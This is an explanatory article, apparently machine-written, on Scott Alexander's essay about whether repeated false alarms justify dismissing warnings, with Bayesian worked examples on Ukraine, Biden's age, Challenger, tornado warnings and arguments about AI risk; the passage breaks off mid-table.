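# Scott Alexander's "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument": whether false alarms justify dismissing AI warnings

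## What the essay argues and the cases it uses

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* is a 2024 essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It is about people who hear repeated warnings of a danger, see nothing happen, and conclude that the danger was never real. Alexander thinks this conclusion is a mistake when the danger grows more likely as people continue the activity they were warned about. He calls the reasoning the generalized anti-caution argument because anyone can use it against any warning.

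The essay came out within days of 20 November 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* lists it after the results of a quiz about AI-made art, which The Browser's *Turing Societies* dates to 20 November. An audio reading appeared on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) on 5 December. Alexander names no single event that prompted the essay, but he had noticed the same reasoning in three current debates, over Western weapons for Ukraine, President Joe Biden's age and safety tests for AI. The United States had just allowed Ukraine to fire long-range American missiles into Russia, Biden had left the presidential race in July, and California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill in September.

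### The argument

Set out in steps, Alexander's reasoning goes like this:

1. Some event will happen at a threshold (a dose, an age, a degree of provocation), and nobody knows where the threshold lies.
2. The chance that the event happens at the next step grows as one goes on.
3. A careful person warns before the threshold, since a warning after it is useless.
4. A careful person who doesn't know the threshold will therefore warn too early, probably several times, and each early warning will look like an error.
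5. So one should expect a run of false alarms even when the danger is real and the person warning is sensible. The run does not discredit the next warning.

The essay makes most of this argument through a toy example. A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor grants that 100 mg was safe but advises against going higher. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. Fed up with a doctor who has been "wrong" three times, the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies.

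In Alexander's drug example, the doctor never said that 250 mg was poisonous, only that nobody had shown it to be safe, but the patient took this as a prediction of harm. Alexander argues that saying "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. That seems right, within limits. A dry day counts much more against a forecaster who promised rain than against one who gave it a 2% chance. Alexander accepts this distinction, and he also excludes dangers that don't become more likely over time. His example is an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so his argument doesn't apply to her warnings.

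The argument depends most on premise 1, which Alexander assumes without defending. One commenter complained that the examples are either trivial (nobody thinks Fidel Castro was immortal because he outlived predictions of his death) or assume the point in dispute. The complaint is fair, but it limits the argument more than it refutes it. The argument can show that three uneventful doses are poor grounds for trusting the fourth, but evidence that the drug is dangerous at all has to come from toxicology, or from its equivalent in the case at hand.

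Even Alexander's drug example is weaker than it looks. It relies on the fact that every substance, including water, is toxic at some dose. But another commenter pointed out that if a drug is only as toxic as water, a worry about its "eventual toxicity" is false in practice, because the patient will never swallow enough to reach the threshold. A third commenter noted that someone who keeps doubling the dose may well have an unpleasant side effect before a fatal one, and can stop then. Researchers who test new drugs on people rely on this when they raise the dose in steps and look for signs of harm before each increase. Their practice supports Alexander's advice to check at every step, but it also suggests that the case for stopping altogether depends on how much warning there is before the danger arrives.

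### Two arguments that people confuse

The November essay doesn't discuss coffee or any other historical technology scare, although it is commonly summarized as a reply to people who say that every new technology once caused a panic. Alexander replied to them in a different essay, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, which Astral Codex Ten published in the spring of 2024.

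Both arguments conclude that we can ignore a current warning, but they rely on different past warnings. The anti-caution argument cites earlier warnings of the same event, as in "you said 250 mg might kill me, and it didn't". The coffeepocalypse argument cites warnings of something else, often by people long dead, as in "they said coffee would ruin society, and it didn't, so you are wrong about AI".

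The anti-caution argument and the coffeepocalypse argument need separate answers. The anti-caution argument is about updating, which means changing a probability in the light of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence favours whichever hypothesis made that evidence more likely. The patient thinks three safe doses should greatly lower the estimated danger of the fourth, but three safe doses were very likely even if the drug is deadly at 1,000 mg. The coffeepocalypse argument, read most charitably, is about a base rate, which is how often events of some kind happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. The problem with this argument is its reference class, because somebody has to explain why coffee and AI belong in the same set and how they chose the other members.

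### Weapons for Ukraine

From 2022, Ukraine's Western backers sent it heavier weapons in stages. They began with HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, followed by ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 km, and then F-16 fighter jets. At each stage, some people feared that Vladimir Putin would respond with a tactical nuclear weapon or a wider war, but he did not. In late 2024, Alexander linked to seven pieces of commentary that he read as concluding that the people who feared this had lost the argument and the West should escalate as far as it liked.

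Alexander says he is no expert on Ukraine, but he argues that Russia must have a red line somewhere, since a nuclear strike on Moscow would surely cross it, and that nobody except perhaps Putin knows where it is. A sensible person who worried about sending HIMARS probably put the chance of escalation at something like 2%, and a few deliveries without escalation should barely change that estimate.

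This case drew the best objections. One commenter followed the seven links, all of which led to tweets, and thought that some of them did not make the argument at all. The first tweet listed Putin's nuclear threats and concluded that they are a routine part of Russian foreign policy. That is a claim about Putin's honesty, and it could be true even if there is a red line somewhere.

The Putin case differs from the drug story because Putin himself draws the red lines, decides what to do when somebody crosses them, and gains if the West believes in lines that aren't there. An outside analyst who warns too early may have done nothing wrong, but when the person who controls the outcome makes a threat and doesn't carry it out, that is evidence of bluffing. It seems to be a good reason to believe the next threat significantly less. It does not show that no threshold exists. The commenter who argued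 this most clearly accepted that some action would doubtless provoke a catastrophic response, but said outsiders must work out which one from Putin's interests because his statements have lost their value.

Other commenters disputed premise 2, arguing that Putin can react and adapt, so the chance of disaster need not rise with each delivery. One suggested that Putin would also give up at some level of pressure, and that Ukraine's backers might reach that level well before the one at which he would use nuclear weapons. Another, who had lived in Russia for ten years, argued that Putin usually escalates first and then backs off when he meets resistance, citing the arrival of North Korean troops and the Ukrainian incursion into Russia's Kursk region. A reply noted that the Kursk incursion came before the North Koreans arrived, which weakens the example somewhat. If either commenter is right,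 the Ukraine case is a poor match for the drug case, where every added milligram increases the risk of death.

Several commenters objected that the course of the war matters far more than the type of weapon. They argued that Putin would not hold back against an armoured column entering Moscow just because its tanks were Ukrainian-made, and that he has little reason to use a nuclear weapon over an American missile that changes nothing at the front. One of them placed the real danger in October 2022, after the Russian line near Kharkiv collapsed. Biden seems to have thought so too, since he told donors that month that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis. On this view the list of deliveries is close to irrelevant, both for the people who found it reassuring and for Alexander, who treats it as a series of rising doses. This is probably the most damaging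 objection, because it takes away his example without disputing his general argument.

The patient loses little by being cautious and declining 1,000 mg of an experimental drug, but Ukraine may lose territory and lives if its allies are cautious. Some commenters predicted that if Russia met no resistance, it would move on to Moldova or Georgia and eventually test a NATO country. Others answered that the war had weakened the Russian army too much for that, and that escalation was by then the bigger risk. Alexander writes that it is always reasonable to be cautious because nobody knows where the line is. But people who fear appeasement can make the same argument: at some level of unpunished conquest Russia will attack NATO, nobody knows the level, and each year without an attack proves little. The argument therefore supports taking both warnings seriously but gives no way to choose between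 them.

Soon afterwards, on 19 November 2024, Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia for the first time with American permission, and Putin approved a nuclear doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Two days later Russia hit Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this attack. Putin described the launch as an answer to the Western missiles. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck long-range bombers from Russia's nuclear forces at bases deep inside the country, and Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones. By the end of 2025 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in the war. Those who call Putin a bluffer can fairly count these as further unfulfilled threats, and the attack on the bombers is a stronger test than any delivery of equipment. But the Oreshnik launch is evidence against the idea that Putin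 never responds.

### Biden's age

In the second case, Alexander admits that he had dismissed the claim that Biden had dementia, and he reconstructs his reasoning. Critics made the claim in 2020, but Biden debated well. They repeated it in 2022, but he gave a good State of the Union address. When they said it again in 2024, Alexander thought they had already discredited themselves. Biden then lost his thread so badly in the debate with Donald Trump on 27 June 2024 that he withdrew from the race within a month.

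Alexander still thinks he was broadly right about the Republican campaign machine, which in his view repeated the charge of dementia at every election to see whether it would stick. He says his mistake was treating the matter as a debate that one side had won, rather than a condition that somebody needed to keep checking. He estimates that an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year. If Alexander had last checked two years earlier, there was an 8% chance that it had developed since, whatever the motives of the people raising the alarm.

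The 4% is a little high for a man of Biden's age but is the right order of magnitude. Martin Prince and colleagues pooled incidence studies for the *World Alzheimer Report 2015* and found 3.9 new cases a year per 1,000 people aged 60 to 64 and about 105 per 1,000 at 90 and over, with the rate doubling roughly every six years. That implies about 3% a year at 80, or 6% over two years. The steep rise also means that premise 2 fits this case better than any other except death. Premise 1 holds only loosely, since some people reach 100 with their minds intact, and Alexander admits that he is idealising.

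An average like this is a poor guide to the risk for one man whom the public could watch. A commenter noted, in discussing Castro and mortality tables, that the deaths at any age are mostly among people who are already ill, so someone in ordinary health has a lower risk than the table gives. The same should hold for dementia, which usually comes on slowly. A figure of 6% over two years is probably too high for a president who had seemed sharp at the last check and far too low for one who was already showing signs.

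The main objection is that the two sides in the quarrel over Biden were interpreting the present, not forecasting. As one commenter described it, Biden would do something odd, Republicans would call it a symptom, and Democrats would call it a stutter or an old habit. On that account, the June debate supplied evidence about Biden's current state that nobody could explain away, rather than revealing that he had finally reached a long-awaited threshold. Others added that the evidence had been there for some time. Biden made few unscripted appearances in 2020, when the pandemic gave every candidate a reason to stay at home, and he still made few in 2021 and 2022, when other Democrats had returned to public life.

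I think the objection is mostly right, but it leaves Alexander with a smaller point that is still useful. Biden's good debate in 2020 was real evidence about his condition then, but weak evidence about his condition four years later, and the false alarms of 2020 could not settle the question for 2024. Settling it required looking at Biden again, and a yearly risk of 3 or 4% is mainly a reason to do so.

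The essay uses the word "dementia" for Biden's condition, but no public medical finding supports it. The White House physician, Kevin O'Connor, reported in February 2024 that a neurological examination had found no sign of stroke, Parkinson's disease or similar disorders, and the White House said that Biden did not need a cognitive test. In June 2024 the public saw a marked decline in Biden, then 81, but its cause is unknown. The serious illness that his office disclosed in May 2025 was prostate cancer.

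Some commenters disputed Alexander's description of his error as one about probability. They thought he had trusted newspapers and officials who hid Biden's condition, and was saying "they cried wolf" to avoid admitting that the Republicans had been right. Others replied that the same newspapers had documented Biden's slips for years, and that a president's staff can arrange for the public to see him mostly on good days. If Biden's staff did this, the good performances that reassured Alexander in 2020 and 2022 were weaker evidence than he thought, regardless of what the people raising the alarm had said.

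## How much a false alarm should change a belief

Alexander's advice depends on how far a false alarm (a warning after which the feared event did not happen at that time) ought to lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer once somebody has put numbers on the competing theories. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of two theories. If each has a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. In this form the rule is:

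odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if theory A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if theory B is true)

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the war in Ukraine as an example. Alexander starts with even odds between two theories, one in which each new type of Western weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and one in which the chance is zero. A delivery without a launch has a probability of 0.98 on the risky theory and 1 on the safe theory, so each one multiplies the odds of the risky theory by 0.98. After three, the odds are 0.94 to 1, which puts the probability of the risky theory at 48.5%. It would take about 34 deliveries without a launch to halve the odds, and nearly 150 to bring the probability down to 5%.

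Bolder forecasters lose credibility much faster after false alarms. Suppose Penny Panic, the invented pundit who predicts a Republican dictatorship at every election, puts the chance at 90%. A listener whose own estimate is 0.00001% gives the two estimates equal weight, which produces a blended estimate of 45%. Three elections pass without a dictatorship. If Penny were right, the probability of that would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The listener's trust in Penny's figure should fall from 50% to about 0.1%, and the blended estimate from 45% to about 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, the same three elections would have left her figure almost as credible as before.

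The false alarms move the listener's estimate back towards its original value, but never below it. Even 0.09% is 9,000 times the listener's estimate before hearing Penny, and it would take seven or eight elections without the predicted event to return to that starting point. On Alexander's account, someone who stops trusting an alarmist should return to whatever risk the other evidence supports, which may still be considerable.

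### Rising and fixed risks

The chance per step is the probability that the event happens at the next dose, year or election, given that it has not happened yet. In a rising-risk case, this chance grows with each step. Alexander's clearest example is Fidel Castro, who died in 2016 at age 90. Pundits kept predicting his death too early, but he was a year older after each failed prediction, and an actuarial table (a list of death rates by age) shows a higher risk for each added year. In a fixed-risk case, the chance stays the same unless new evidence arrives. Alexander puts Penny's dictatorship in this group.

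Some of Alexander's commenters doubted even that. They described American politics as a cycle in which each party answers the other's abuses with worse ones, which would mean the risk to democracy rises over time. Bayes' rule can't settle the disagreement, because the risk at each step is one of its inputs. An argument that the risk is rising has to rest on what is known about how the danger works.

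Alexander's Ukraine calculation has a related flaw. His argument requires the risk to grow with each provocation, but he keeps it at 2%, so the calculation is the same as it would be for Penny if she forecast 2%. It shows that a forecast of a small chance stays credible after a few steps in which nothing happens, whether or not the risk is rising. The table repeats the calculation with a chance that doubles each time (2%, 4%, 8% and so on). Its figures for the next step are the belief in the risky theory multiplied by the chance for that step under that theory.

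| Quiet steps so far | Constant 2%: belief in risky theory | Constant 2%: chance at next step | Doubling: belief in risky theory | Doubling: chance at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 1.0% | 48.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 1.0% | 46.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 1.0% | 42.1% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 0.9% | 33.1% | 21.2% |

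After three quiet steps, someone who thinks the risk is doubling should believe in the risky theory slightly less than at the start, but should think the next step about seven times as dangerous as the first. This supports Alexander better than his own calculation does. Even a rise much smaller than doubling can increase the danger. With even odds on the risky theory and a 2% chance now, the next step is more dangerous if the chance rises above about 2.02%. Later, when the chance is already high, it has to rise much more. At the same even odds, if the risky theory gave a 50% chance for a step that passed quietly, it would have to give more than 75% for the next step to be more dangerous overall.

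### When to conclude that it will never happen

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked how many safe doses it would take before the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. Another replied with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. The first quiet day should barely change the belief, because even if the event is coming, there was a 99.9% chance that it would not come that day. After 500 quiet days the belief is still 98%. After 990 it is about 50%, because only a hundredth of the original 99% remains, which is about equal to the original 1% of doubt. Over those 990 days, the chance that the event happens the next day rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

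Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general formula. In their main example a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. If L is the starting belief, n the number of drawers and i the number already found empty, then:

- belief that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i) ÷ (n − iL)
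- chance that it is in the next drawer = L ÷ (n − iL)

Each empty drawer lowers the belief that the letter is in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer. After seven empty drawers, the belief has dropped from 80% to 33%, while the chance for the last drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. One student explained this by treating the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that nobody can open. Each empty drawer leaves fewer places where the letter could be, so every remaining place becomes more likely, including the two locked drawers.

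Few people reason this way unaided. Of 61 American students, only 12 said both that the belief should fall and that the chance for the next drawer should rise, and none got the numbers right. Some treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk, no matter how many drawers were empty. Others subtracted ten points for each empty drawer and ended at 10% instead of the correct 33%. The doctor makes the first mistake if he never accepts that a drug is harmless, and the patient who treats three safe doses as nearly conclusive makes a mistake close to the second. In a later round, Falk and colleagues described the desk with two locked drawers, and a third of a new group solved the problem, but none of them could then solve the same problem about a late bus.

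The formula also shows that a belief held with certainty at the start never weakens. Falk and colleagues use a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts conceals a pearl, so L stays at 100% after any number of empty busts. Alexander's claim that Russia must have a red line somewhere is similar, because no quiet delivery can count against it. But the West needs to know whether the line lies within the range of things it might actually do, and nobody should be certain of that. Even a very small doubt can grow. One commenter imagined guessing a number between 1 and 100 with a 0.1% suspicion that it is outside that range. Once the first 99 numbers have been ruled out, the suspicion is 9%.

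For most dangers, no number of false alarms rules the danger out completely. In the drug case, a reply on Astral Codex Ten suggested estimating in advance how likely each dose is to be the lowest lethal one, then ruling out doses as they prove safe. The doctor should give up his warning once most of the doses that seemed likely to kill have proved safe, so when he gives it up depends on what he expected at the start. With AI it is hard even to choose what to measure, since time, computing power and the amount of training data are all candidates.

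A separate reply considered what to think if Castro had lived to 150, comparing the theory that he is mortal with the theory that he has found the Fountain of Youth. Suppose, for illustration, that the second theory starts with a probability of one in a billion, and that one 90-year-old man in 100,000 reaches 110. Castro's 110th birthday would then multiply the odds of immortality by 100,000, raising them to only 1 in 10,000. Reaching 150 would count heavily against the theory that he is mortal. But other commenters noted that almost every claim of a life beyond 120 has turned out to rest on a wrong birth date or a fraud, so a clerical error would still be the better explanation.

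### Can anything prove the warning wrong?

A warning about advanced AI can be tested if it comes with numbers. One commenter complained that nobody could falsify such warnings, and compared them to the biblical saying that nobody knows the day or the hour. That complaint is correct only about warnings that something will happen "eventually". If a forecaster gives a 2% chance on each occasion and is right, the chance that nothing happens is 36% over 50 occasions but only 5% over 150. Forecasts of rising risk eventually become easier to refute, because the probability they give approaches 100%. If the doubling theory in the table reaches a step where it gives a 64% chance, and nothing happens, belief in it drops from 33% to 15%.

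This only works if the forecaster commits to the numbers beforehand. If a doctor raises the suspected lethal dose after each safe one and never becomes less sure that the drug is deadly, no patient's survival could disprove the doctor's claim. The anti-caution argument is a fair response to that doctor.

Some tests also take too long to help anyone alive now. One commenter thought that one year without superintelligent AI proves little, 50 years proves much more, and 1,000 years probably settles the question. If a danger would end the world, there can be no past cases of it to learn from. Another commenter pointed out that people who ignore every unprecedented threat can never stop one. Someone replied that many people want proof of a plausible mechanism before they act, and that this filters out many dangers that are unlikely to materialize. When a long record is impossible, it seems more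 useful to ask how the harm would happen.

### Missing warning signs and the Challenger disaster

Several commenters thought that smaller signs usually come before a disaster. Putin, for example, could arm the West's enemies before using a nuclear weapon. If such signs are likely, their absence is evidence of safety, and it can be far stronger evidence than the absence of the disaster itself. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of feeling perfectly well after each dose of a dangerous drug, and a 95% chance after each dose of a harmless one. If the initial probability that the drug is dangerous is 50%, it falls to about 3% after three doses with no symptoms. Alexander's calculations don't include this kind of evidence. It is the best argument for people who find an uneventful record reassuring, provided they can say which signs they expected and somebody looked for them.

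Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) describes how NASA saw warning signs and misread them. Feynman, a physicist, served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven, and his observations were an appendix to its report. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence about who was right. By Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, they would have lowered belief in the engineers' figure only from 50% to 44%. The one loss then multiplied the odds in the engineers' favour by 1,000.

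But NASA had more evidence than a count of safe flights. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has already failed. He compared relying on earlier flights to taking comfort from the first safe shot in Russian roulette.

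Feynman's case extends Alexander's argument to risks that do not rise from flight to flight. The erosion varied for reasons that nobody understood, so it might have gone three times deeper on any flight. Past survival is therefore poor proof of safety even when the risk is fixed. But Feynman also wrote that if the true risk were not very small, a reasonable number of flights would produce troubles and near failures. This limits Alexander's argument, because a long record without such problems would have been good evidence for the managers' position.

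### Trust in the person who warns

Most people cannot estimate the risk of nuclear escalation or an experimental drug themselves, so they rely on someone who can. A false alarm is therefore evidence about both the danger and the reliability of the person who raised it. The doctor in Alexander's story advises against every dose. He would give the same warning at 1,000 mg whether or not that dose were deadly, so the patient is right to learn nothing new from hearing it again. The patient's mistake is to treat the danger itself as refuted. Alexander comes close to saying this when he describes warnings as reminders of a risk that people should already have estimated. This concedes a lot, because a listener who cannot make that estimate needs another source for it. One commenter suggested that three warnings from the same person mean little, but that the danger may really be getting closer if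 the number of people warning grows from one to two to ten.

Alexander had complained about false alarms himself in a 2016 essay on his earlier blog, *You Are Still Crying Wolf*. He opposed Donald Trump but argued that critics who called Trump openly racist or a white supremacist were exaggerating, and that nobody would believe them when a worse candidate came along. The space writer Robert Zimmerman, in *You are still crying wolf*, quotes Alexander's lament at the end of the essay that "we already wasted all those terms this year". Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *It's crying wolf all the way down*, agrees that the charge of white supremacy was overstated but thinks Alexander overstates his own case too.

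The 2016 and 2024 essays are compatible. In 2016 Alexander was criticizing people who made confident claims about the present, and by Bayes' rule they should lose credibility quickly when they are wrong. In 2024 he was defending people who said that something might happen. But listeners may not hear the difference. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Konold that some people turn probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, so that 20% means "it won't happen" and 80% means "it will". To someone who thinks like this, a doctor who says "this might not be safe" has predicted harm, and is wrong if none occurs.

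About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, so researchers can use them to test whether false alarms make people stop heeding warnings. The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the country and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. Because casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people took shelter, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people what they had done during 17 recent episodes of severe weather. The odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in the county's false-alarm rate.

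The residents did not seem to know their county's false-alarm rate. Almost two-thirds said that false alarms hardly ever happened in their area, and residents' impressions of the rate did not predict what they did, so they probably were not consciously trusting the forecasters less. Only about one in nine of the households called took part, the counties may have differed in other ways, and Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about the result. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had mostly found no such effect. A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether they took protective action.

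Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Alexander wants listeners to draw this distinction, and many evidently do without being told. Tornado forecasters are easier to defend than his doctor because they do not issue a warning every day and about a quarter of their warnings come true. Even if their skill never changed and each warning were independent, any three in a row would all be false about 42% of the time.

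## What past scares about other technologies show

The coffeepocalypse argument is that AI will be safe because an earlier fear proved unfounded. Its name comes from a Twitter thread about coffee, but Alexander had seen the argument many times before, usually with overpopulation or global cooling as the example. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* he tries to work out why intelligent people find it convincing. He thinks that, on its face, it is no better than arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly believed halibut weren't fish.

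### What one failed scare can prove

Perhaps people tell the coffee story to show that fears can be wrong, so the fear of AI might be wrong too. Alexander answers that this refutes only someone who is completely certain that AI will be disastrous, and few people are. He compares it to telling someone who expects to lose the lottery that another person once won. That shows winning is possible, but the person is still right to be very confident of losing.

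The coffee story might also remind readers of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and lead them to conclude that most scares come to nothing. Alexander replies with cases in which people worried too little, such as tobacco, which killed a great many of its users, and leaded petrol, which poisoned children. Before relying on the pattern, someone would have to show that people worry needlessly more often than they worry too little. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this, and that it may be impossible to show.

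Leaded petrol also shows that a true warning can look false for decades. Alice Hamilton and other public health experts warned about it in 1925, but the United States only began to phase it out in the 1970s. For much of the time in between, anyone listing groundless scares could have included their warning.

Alexander's last attempt treats coffee as one piece of evidence among many. A writer who argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine might mention that Russia has good tanks, which seems to be some evidence but doesn't settle the matter. How strong that evidence is depends on how the writer found it. If a hundred things matter in a war, Russia is bound to be better at some of them, so a writer looking for Russian advantages would have found one whichever side was going to win.

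Suppose, using invented numbers, that either 90% or 10% of past scares were false alarms, and that both are equally likely. If a scare picked at random turns out to be a false alarm, the probability that 90% were false alarms rises from 50% to 90%. If someone went looking for a false alarm and found one, the probability stays at 50%, because they would have found one either way. Alexander adds that even a random case would mean little, since people already know a great deal about which things are dangerous.

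Coffee is an awkward example of a false alarm. The rulers in the story feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and Alexander notes that meetings there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. Whether the alarm was false depends on whether it is judged as a warning about the drink or about political unrest.

### The same mistake on the other side

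Alexander then looks for this reasoning among people who share his worries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In a September 1933 speech, Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". By the usual account, Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now admits that it has the same form as the coffee argument. A counterexample is perpetual motion, which experts correctly called impossible.

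The story of Rutherford's mistake is a little less weak than the other, because some people do treat the danger from AI as impossible. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact". Rutherford's mistake is a small reason to doubt a claim that strong, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the danger is 1% or 30%.

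Others who worry about AI are less careful than Alexander here. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say the past is an unreliable basis for predicting that AI will be safe. Yet they also argue that people a generation ago would have thought many of today's AI systems impossible, which is Russell's argument again.

### Better versions from Alexander's readers

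One commenter suggested that the argument is really about people who profit from fear. People learn from experience that when a stranger frightens them and then offers to sell them protection, the threat is usually exaggerated. This rule is better than "most scares are false" because it depends on why somebody is giving the warning. It fits some AI warnings better than others. Some of the people who warn about AI run AI companies. But Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 because he feared that its AI systems could have devastating effects and wanted to be free to criticize the company (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

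One commenter, a teacher, complained that whenever he worries about his pupils, somebody quotes Plato grumbling about the young. Another defended the quotation, arguing that if older people make the same complaint in every century, whatever the young are like, the complaint isn't evidence about the young. This is probably the best defence of the coffeepocalypse argument, because it works even if coffee and AI aren't alike. It requires only that people would be alarmed about AI whether or not it was dangerous. In that case their alarm isn't evidence, and we have to judge AI by whatever else we know about it, which might still be worrying. But one old quotation can't show that older people make this complaint in every century. Commenters also pointed out that the popular version is a fake, and that Athens did decline in the century in question.

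Other readers read the argument as distrust of long-range forecasts. Alexander had cited the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as mass deaths that people had predicted. One commenter knew someone who would reply that nobody predicted them far enough ahead to count. That seems right, at least for AIDS. If most disasters come without warning and most predicted disasters never happen, then forecasts of disaster are poor evidence, but by the same reasoning so are forecasts that all will be well.

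### The long record of failed alarms

A long list of failed predictions is harder to dismiss than one story about coffee. The CSIS commentary cites a 1964 New Republic article that announced an age of famine. It also cites writers of the early 1970s who thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, though eight billion now live on it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, running from nuclear war and pollution through overpopulation and global warming to AI.

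In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) recounts that after the First World War a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Instead the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. According to Mueller, people then became alarmed about Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI.

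Unlike the coffee story, the argument one can build on such a record is a claim about a base rate. It is roughly that eminent people have often predicted catastrophe and described convincingly how it would happen, but the catastrophe has hardly ever followed. A convincing story from an eminent person is therefore weak evidence, and anyone assessing a new warning should start from a low probability.

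Mueller also recognizes that forecasters of AI disaster are harder to prove wrong than Morgenthau was. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and everyone survives, they can say they were 90% right. That is true of a single forecast, but many forecasts can be tested together. If people had given each of 30 unrelated catastrophes a 10% chance, and those estimates were right, there would be only about a 4% chance that none would happen. If none did, that would be strong evidence against their judgement. Mueller's examples don't allow this test because most were flat predictions without a probability.

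A low base rate is only a starting point. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, part of his public dispute with Alexander, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 would need evidence about 250 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not to reach even the lower figure. A sceptic can fairly ask Alexander for evidence that strong, but he can fairly ask where the 1 in 1,000 came from. It can't be derived from Mueller's list, because Mueller, like the coffee writer, chose predictions that had failed. Even so, some were partly right. The next European war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though hardly any chemical weapons were used and the continent's civilization survived.

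### What a fair base rate would need

To turn such lists into a base rate, someone would have to define the reference class and collect its members regardless of how they turned out. The choice of class can determine the answer. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a crude rule for estimating an event's probability from its record: add one to the number of times it happened, add two to the number of cases, and divide. For a class of 100 feared technologies, none of which caused the feared disaster, the rule gives about 1%. A commenter thought the fears of the Manhattan Project's scientists were a closer match for those of Hinton and Russell. If leading experts have feared human extinction from only three technologies, and none has yet caused it, the rule gives 20%. With so few cases, that figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

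How often past warnings came true also depends on which harms are counted. Warnings that tobacco and leaded petrol would cause serious harm were right, but they give Alexander little support when the warning is of extinction, because no such warning has ever come true.

Swoboda and colleagues object to treating AI as just another technology, because if superintelligent AI is dangerous, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. This is a good reason to doubt that the record of past technologies applies to AI, since people made many of them safe by noticing the harm and fixing it. But having only one chance makes a mistake harder to repair, which doesn't show that a mistake is likely.

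### How many alleged false alarms were false

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a risk needlessly. They found the cases by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts. They counted a case as a real false positive if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. They looked for this evidence first from international scientific panels, then from national agencies, and in journal articles if neither had reviewed the subject.

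Only four of the 88 passed. About a third turned out to be real risks and another third were undecided. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later account of the work, give examples of each verdict:

| Verdict | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence supports the danger | Acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests |
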